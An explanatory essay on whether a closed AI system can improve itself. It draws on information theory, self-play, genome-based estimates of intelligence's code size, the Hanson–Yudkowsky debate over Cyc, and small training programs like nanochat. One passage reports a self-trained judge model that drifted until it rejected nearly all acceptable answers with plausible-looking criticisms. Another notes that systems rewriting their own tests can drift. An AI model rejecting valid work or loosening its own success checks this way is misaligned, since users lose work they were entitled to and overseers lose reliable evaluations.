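Suppose somebody flips a coin and hides the result. A closed AI has only a 50% chance of guessing it, however long it thinks. Designing a more intelligent successor won't help, because the successor won't know the result either. The commenter who compared the two AlphaZeros considered this the true core of @atroyn's argument, but added that people who expect recursive self-improvement don't assume otherwise.

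Many facts, such as yesterday's weather in Lagos or the name of the person next door, are like the coin in that they could have been otherwise. Yudkowsky accepts this, and writes in his post that looking at the stars is good for finding out where in the universe you are. So a closed system can improve only at things that follow from what it already contains, including mathematics, games with known rules, writing faster software and drawing better conclusions from data it already has. It couldn't become a good doctor if its source code contained nothing about human bodies.

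Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply a general version of this limit to AI training. They start from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about the source that the data came from. Let X be the task that a model should learn and Z_t the model after t rounds of training. If each new model learns only from its predecessor's output, then

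I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t)

where I(A; B) is the number of bits that B reveals about A. Li and colleagues call such a loop information-closed. At best it preserves what the model knows about the task, and in practice errors pile up.

They describe training a model to judge whether other models' answers met a user's requirements. The model had to infer those requirements itself, and each round of training used its own earlier judgments. Although the answers stayed the same, it accepted fewer of them every round, until it rejected nearly all of them. Its criticisms looked reasonable at each step.

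Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reach a similar conclusion without mentioning the task at all. Suppose a model assigns probabilities Q to possible texts, and we train a successor with probabilities R to imitate its output. The successor's expected error is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

where H(Q) is the entropy of the model's output, which the successor can't change, and D(Q‖R) measures how far R differs from Q. The second term is zero when R = Q and positive otherwise, so the best possible successor is an exact copy.

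Real training uses a finite sample, which makes things worse. In the simplest model that Zenil and colleagues analyse, each generation draws N samples from the previous one and copies their frequencies. On average, the chance that two random outputs differ falls by 1/N of its value each generation. With 100 samples, it halves in about 69 generations, and eventually every output is the same.

A little outside data can prevent this. If outside data make up half of the first update, a third of the next, then a quarter and so on, the model's original error disappears in the long run, even though the share of outside data shrinks towards zero. But if the shares are a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, half of the original error remains. This calculation leaves out noise from finite samples. Zenil and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on whether something independent of the model's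 current predictions can show that they are wrong.

### A referee inside the program

These results don't settle the question against closed systems, because they use "closed" in a different sense. AlphaZero can run as a closed system in the sense of the original argument, since it needs no input once it has started and a pseudorandom generator can supply all its random choices. It learns to prefer the moves that led to wins, as decided by the rules of the game, rather than simply imitating its own play. Zenil and colleagues therefore say that self-play is not a closed loop in their sense, and neither is a theorem prover that works with a sound proof checker. The criterion for success has to be independent of the model's current estimates, but it can be part of the program. A few pages of source code are enough for the rules of chess or for a proof checker.

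Li and colleagues also count proof checkers as external signals, and attribute their value to the information they add about the task. That explanation works for a signal about a hidden coin flip, but not for chess. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so a program that contains the rules can't gain any more information, in Shannon's sense, about the best move. The referee's verdicts add zero bits, but AlphaZero still improves because it lacked computation rather than information.

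Zenil and colleagues distinguish the information that data contain from the part that a learner can extract with limited effort. Their example amounts to a prize hidden in one of many boxes. If there are 1,024 boxes, for example, the prize's location contains 10 bits of information. Someone who opens half of them gains 5.5 bits on average, though the contents of the boxes haven't changed. Similarly, a closed system that searches for proofs or good chess moves is extracting information that it already contains.

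A system with an independent criterion can still stop improving. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) discusses language models that invent problems, solve them and learn from the results. Many of these systems improve for a few rounds and then stall or get worse, even in mathematics and programming, where a fixed checker is available. One system's problem generator drifted towards trivial problems, such as functions that return their input unchanged.

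Liu and colleagues use epiplexity to explain the stalling. Problems that are too easy contain little structure, and problems that are far too hard look like noise, so a system keeps learning only if it keeps producing problems of intermediate difficulty. AlphaZero does this almost automatically, because its opponent is always about as strong as it is. Liu and colleagues recommend letting the model grow as it learns, so that it can absorb more structure. They also recommend having it seek out new information, because they consider a system without outside data fundamentally bounded. They are clearly right about contingent facts. In mathematics, however, a closed program with unlimited memory could enlarge its own model and would never run out of harder problems, though it would still need a good way to choose among them.

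Zenil and colleagues consider it harder for a system to improve at everything, because it may also have to improve its own standards of success. This problem doesn't arise in chess, where the rules are fixed. A system that rewrites its own tests can drift, like the judge that rejected nearly everything. This seems a better reason for doubt than anything in the argument from Kolmogorov complexity, but it is a design difficulty, and Zenil and colleagues do not claim a universal impossibility theorem.

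### Open systems and the question of speed

AI development in 2026 is not closed in any of these senses. Models learn from human writing, programmers run the models' code on real computers, and users report problems. But AI does a growing share of the work. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Even if that figure reached 100%, the process could remain open because, as Zenil and colleagues point out, a system that needs no human help can still read instruments, run experiments and submit its ideas to independent tests.

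Yudkowsky's reply removes one argument against the possibility of self-improvement, even in a closed system, but it gives no reason to think that self-improvement would be fast or would continue without limit. His 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* takes up that question and identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more improvement a system gets when it uses its improved abilities to improve itself again. The bound on K allows these returns to shrink or grow. If each round yields half as much as the one before, the total stays below twice the first round's gain, but if each yields 10% more, the total grows exponentially.

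## How much of a general intelligence must be written by hand?

Yudkowsky doesn't estimate in *Complexity and Intelligence* how much of a general intelligence must be written by hand. His 400-bit universe and 15-state machine would need unlimited computing power, so we can infer little from them about the length of a practical program. But the post argues that more intelligence doesn't require more Kolmogorov complexity, which removes one reason to expect the amount to be vast. If it did, programmers would have to put in nearly all of that complexity at the beginning, because a closed program can gain hardly any after it starts. Without that requirement, the amount of code is an ordinary engineering question, and the evidence comes from biology and existing AI systems.

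### Four quantities called complexity

People who call a mind complex may mean the amount of code somebody had to write, the finished system's Kolmogorov complexity, the space it takes up in memory, or the work needed to find the code. These can differ enormously. One line of code can fill a disk with zeros, which take up a lot of space but have almost no Kolmogorov complexity. A program that records coin flips gains Kolmogorov complexity that nobody wrote. A formula of ten symbols may take ten years to find.

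The day before the post appeared, Yudkowsky had used the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers couldn't have written down a good move for every position, because there are too many. If they had recorded the moves they considered good, the program would have played no better than they did. Instead they programmed the rules of chess and a search for winning moves, which found moves they would have missed.

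Deep Blue did get some help from strong players. According to the encyclopedia article *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin fine-tuned its chess knowledge before the second match with Kasparov, and three other grandmasters provided its library of openings. Deep Blue also used a summary of earlier grandmaster games to choose its first moves. So its Kolmogorov complexity included a good deal of human chess knowledge. But after the opening, it relied mainly on searching 200 million positions a second, and AlphaZero later needed no human games.

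### What a learner has to start with

Programmers can write even less by hand if the program learns, but the program needs a prior to start from. Yudkowsky writes in his post that a mind can update on an event only if it already accepts some rule of the form "If I see this, it means that".

David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem, which Yudkowsky doesn't mention in the post, is a precise version of a related point. It covers every function that assigns 0 or 1 to each input in a finite set. A learner is given a function's values for some inputs and has to predict its value for a new one. Averaged uniformly over all the functions, every learner is right exactly half the time. This is because each function can be paired with the one that differs from it only on the new input. The learner is given the same examples for both, so it makes the same prediction for both, which is right for exactly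 one.

The theorem sets no minimum length for the prior, so it does not show that a capable learner must contain a great deal of built-in knowledge. To do better than chance, a learner has to favour some functions over others, and roughly the same functions have to be more likely in the world. The rule for choosing between functions can be very short, such as "prefer the function with the shortest program".

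The uniform average hides this because nearly all functions, like nearly all strings, are patternless. If each input consists of 20 yes-or-no answers, there are about a million possible inputs and 2^1,048,576 functions. A learner that does badly on patternless functions loses very little in a world with simple laws. Legg's short predictor shows that a small prior can be enough to learn every sequence that anyone could feasibly compute.

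That predictor is far too slow to be practical, though. A longer prior could greatly reduce the time and data needed, so the practical question is how long the prior must be for a mind to learn at a useful speed. Humans are the obvious example.

### Estimates from the genome

Mahoney's message listing the complexity argument against self-improvement also contains a counterargument. Evolution used about 10^7 bits of genetic information to produce brains that can learn about 10^9 bits of knowledge. The inherited part would then be about 1.25 megabytes, a hundredth of what a person learns. Mahoney concluded that our own code isn't too large for us to understand.

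Smith (2006), in *Information content of human intelligence and life*, reaches a much smaller figure by considering only what distinguishes humans from unintelligent animals. Smith treats development as a chain from DNA through proteins and cells to the brain, and takes the stage with the shortest description to be the network of chemical interactions inside the cell.

The network in the smaller of Smith's two models has 33,000 kinds of molecule: 23,000 proteins and 10,000 others. Smith assumes that two other kinds directly affect each kind, that 48 bits are enough to record the strengths of its interactions, and that another 5 bits give its starting concentration. Smith puts the total at 2.4 million bits. The formula gives about 2.7 million, but the other uncertainties are much larger. The second model also counts the segments from which cells assemble their RNA messages, and its total is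 32 million bits.

Smith then keeps only 2% of each total, because human and chimpanzee genomes are about 98% alike. This leaves 6 or 81 kilobytes, give or take a factor of four, for whatever makes humans intelligent and chimpanzees not.

The last step seems the weakest. Two per cent of the genome needn't hold two per cent of the relevant information, and the 6 kilobytes describe only a modification to an ape, so they would be useless to a programmer who didn't already have a description of the ape. The whole network, at 300 kilobytes to 4 megabytes, is a better guide to what someone starting from nothing would need, although much of it must concern things unrelated to intelligence, such as the liver and immune system. As a check, Smith also counted the known differences between the two genomes outside "junk" DNA, which gave an upper limit of 2 to 4 million bits, or 250 to 500 kilobytes,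 before any reduction for the later stages of the chain.

Even 4 megabytes is small for ordinary software. Smith's table of program sizes includes a 157-megabyte Fortran mathematics library.

But a genome can't do anything without a living cell to read it, and the cell relies on chemistry to fold its proteins. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the cell and the laws of chemistry act as the interpreter, and a program can be short because its language has powerful instructions built in. The laws of chemistry may also be short when written out, but simulating them for a whole growing body is far beyond any computer, so a programmer would have to replace them with something faster and perhaps much longer.

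The environment also contributes, since a person raised in total darkness would end up blind. In a message to the SL4 mailing list on 14 July 2006, Yudkowsky argued that the genes evolved in a world that always had light and determine what the developing brain does with it, so the blindness doesn't mean that light carries the software of the visual cortex.

Culture adds far more information. Smith estimates that people absorb about 5 bits a second from reading or listening, and at that rate they would absorb 2.4 million bits in only about 130 hours. A human-like mind may therefore need much more information than the genome holds, but programmers wouldn't have to write most of it, because it already exists in books.

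### Finding a short program

Short code can still be extremely hard to find. There are about 2^48,000 possible programs of 6 kilobytes. Smith estimates that between 10^42 and 10^44 organisms have lived on Earth, not counting viruses. If 10^44 organisms had each tested one random program, evolution would have made about 2^146 attempts, enough to find one particular string of about 146 bits.

These numbers rule out blind search, but people write 6-kilobyte programs all the time. They can because they know what the pieces do and can test them separately. Many different programs might also produce intelligence, which would make one easier to find. But nobody understood intelligence the way programmers understand a sorting routine.

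The computer scientist Eric Baum based a theory of the mind on the contrast between short code and long search. In *What Is Thought?* (2004), he argued that evolution packed the results of an enormous computation into compact code, and that this code works in new situations because it is so compact. He estimated the code's size, starting from an experiment in which about one in 10^11 random protein fragments could bind ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy. If every protein's function is about that rare, specifying a protein takes 37 bits. With Smith's correction of an arithmetic mistake, the total for some 23,000 genes, doubled to allow for regulation, is 1.7 million bits.

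If Baum is right, anyone who wants to build a mind may have to repeat much of evolution's computation. Baum told Yudkowsky on SL4 that crafting the software was "hard" in the technical sense of being NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems whose solutions are easy to check but for which nobody knows a fast general method.

Yudkowsky replied that if every solution were that hard to find, 10^44 trials would have been far too few, and evolution would have produced no intelligence until it hit on the human kind by luck. In fact it produced a long series of gradually better brains. He agreed that *optimal* intelligence is NP-hard and probably beyond any computer, but thought that an AI could improve enormously on evolution's work before this mattered.

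His technical argument proves less than he suggested. NP-hardness is about exact solutions to the hardest cases, and it doesn't rule out steady progress towards good solutions. Finding the shortest delivery route is NP-hard, yet companies get good routes by starting with poor ones and improving them step by step. But this also means that calling intelligence NP-hard is little reason to think finding a useful design must take as much computation as evolution used.

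Yudkowsky also guessed that evolution can store only about one bit per generation in the genome. Humans and chimpanzees separated about 6 million years ago, which is roughly 300,000 generations of 20 years. At that rate, the human line could have gained about 300,000 bits, or 37 kilobytes, which falls between Smith's two figures.

Baum attributed most of the difference between humans and apes to language, which lets people pass on ways of thinking and improve them over many lifetimes. Yudkowsky found it plausible that a lot of our mental software is cultural, but he compared human advice to instructions for pulling the levers of a huge machine, and he thought most of the power was in the machine. "Try to falsify your theories" can help a person think, but carving it on a rock achieves nothing. Two years later, he made a similar objection to the largest attempt to write knowledge into a computer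 by hand.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Cyc

That attempt was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that the project had taken a person-century of work by then, and that its staff had handcrafted about a million axioms of common sense covering some 100,000 concepts. Lenat's earlier program Eurisko had stalled, and he concluded that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they had so little knowledge. In the talk *Computers versus Common Sense*, he said that computers lacked the "millions of pieces of general knowledge" that people share. Cyc was supposed to need hand-coding only until it had enough knowledge to read, ask questions and learn for itself.

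The economist Robin Hanson defended this plan on 1 December 2008, four weeks after Yudkowsky's post on complexity. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. Hanson thought Lenat's lesson from Eurisko was reasonable and that architecture (the general design of a system, rather than what it knows) was overrated. If so, a sudden leap in AI from a new design was less likely. Hanson added in 2010 that minds resemble cities, which work well because people have got many details right, and that no deep theory would allow a vast improvement all at once.

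Yudkowsky called most of Cyc's contents "fake knowledge". He proposed replacing every English name in the system with a random label and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play just as well after this change, but he thought little in Cyc would survive except some simple mathematics. Hanson objected that replacing every word you spoke or heard with a random label would also leave you unable to converse. Yudkowsky answered that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, although a chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson replied that computers already did many things that chimpanzees can't, and that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be a good place to start.

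Both had a point about the random labels. The test shows how much of the database's apparent meaning comes from the person reading the labels. But changing the names in Cyc's database consistently wouldn't change its logical deductions, so the test doesn't show that the database is useless.

### Code and weights

Lenat never got Cyc to the stage where it could learn most of what it needed by reading. He was still working on it after nearly 40 years, when he gave the interview *Cyc and the Quest to Solve Common Sense Reasoning in AI* on the Lex Fridman Podcast. In 2023, the year of his death, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed combining Cyc's kind of explicit reasoning with language models.

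Hanson expected AI systems to be able to use Cyc's database well before they could use ordinary human writing. Instead, language models learned from ordinary writing, and their developers didn't need Cyc. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* took Hanson's admiration for Cyc to mean that intelligence would need a lot of custom engineering for each skill. If that is what Hanson meant, language models are strong evidence against it.

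A complete training program can now be quite short. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published nanochat, which covers every stage of making a small chatbot, from preparing text to answering questions on a web page, in about 8,000 lines of code (about a third of a megabyte). The basic model has about 560 million weights, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. At two bytes each, they take up 1.1 gigabytes, more than 3,000 times as much as the code. Programmers can make the model larger by changing one setting.

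Nanochat relies on large software libraries beyond its own 8,000 lines, but those libraries mostly make general calculations fast. In February 2026 Karpathy published microgpt, a 200-line Python file that trains and runs a tiny language model without outside libraries. Neither program produces anything like a general intelligence, and the leading companies need far more code to prepare data and coordinate thousands of chips. Still, their programmers don't write down the rules of French grammar or the capital of France. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has about a trillion weights, too many for anyone to have written by hand.

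Lenat and Hanson were therefore right that an AI needs an enormous amount of content, but wrong to expect that people would have to encode it first. Yudkowsky was right to expect more from general methods of learning. However, language models show that a computer can learn a great deal from words alone. A model receives each word or piece of a word as an arbitrary number, so shuffling those numbers consistently before training would barely change what it learns.

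Greater computing power played a large part in this. In a discussion under MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] I Heart CYC*, a reader called aaronde pointed out that people learn almost everything they know from a starting set of instructions smaller than some existing software. aaronde suggested that if existing AI designs were already good enough, AI systems might be learning slowly only because their computers were too weak.

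Language models are evidence against the need for vast hand-written code, but they are not evidence about closed systems. The weights are computed from the training code, the data and some random choices, so their Kolmogorov complexity can't be much greater than that of these inputs combined. In nanochat's case, the code contributes less than a megabyte, and the random choices come from a short seed. Almost everything else comes from about 11 billion tokens of text, most of which people wrote for other people to read.
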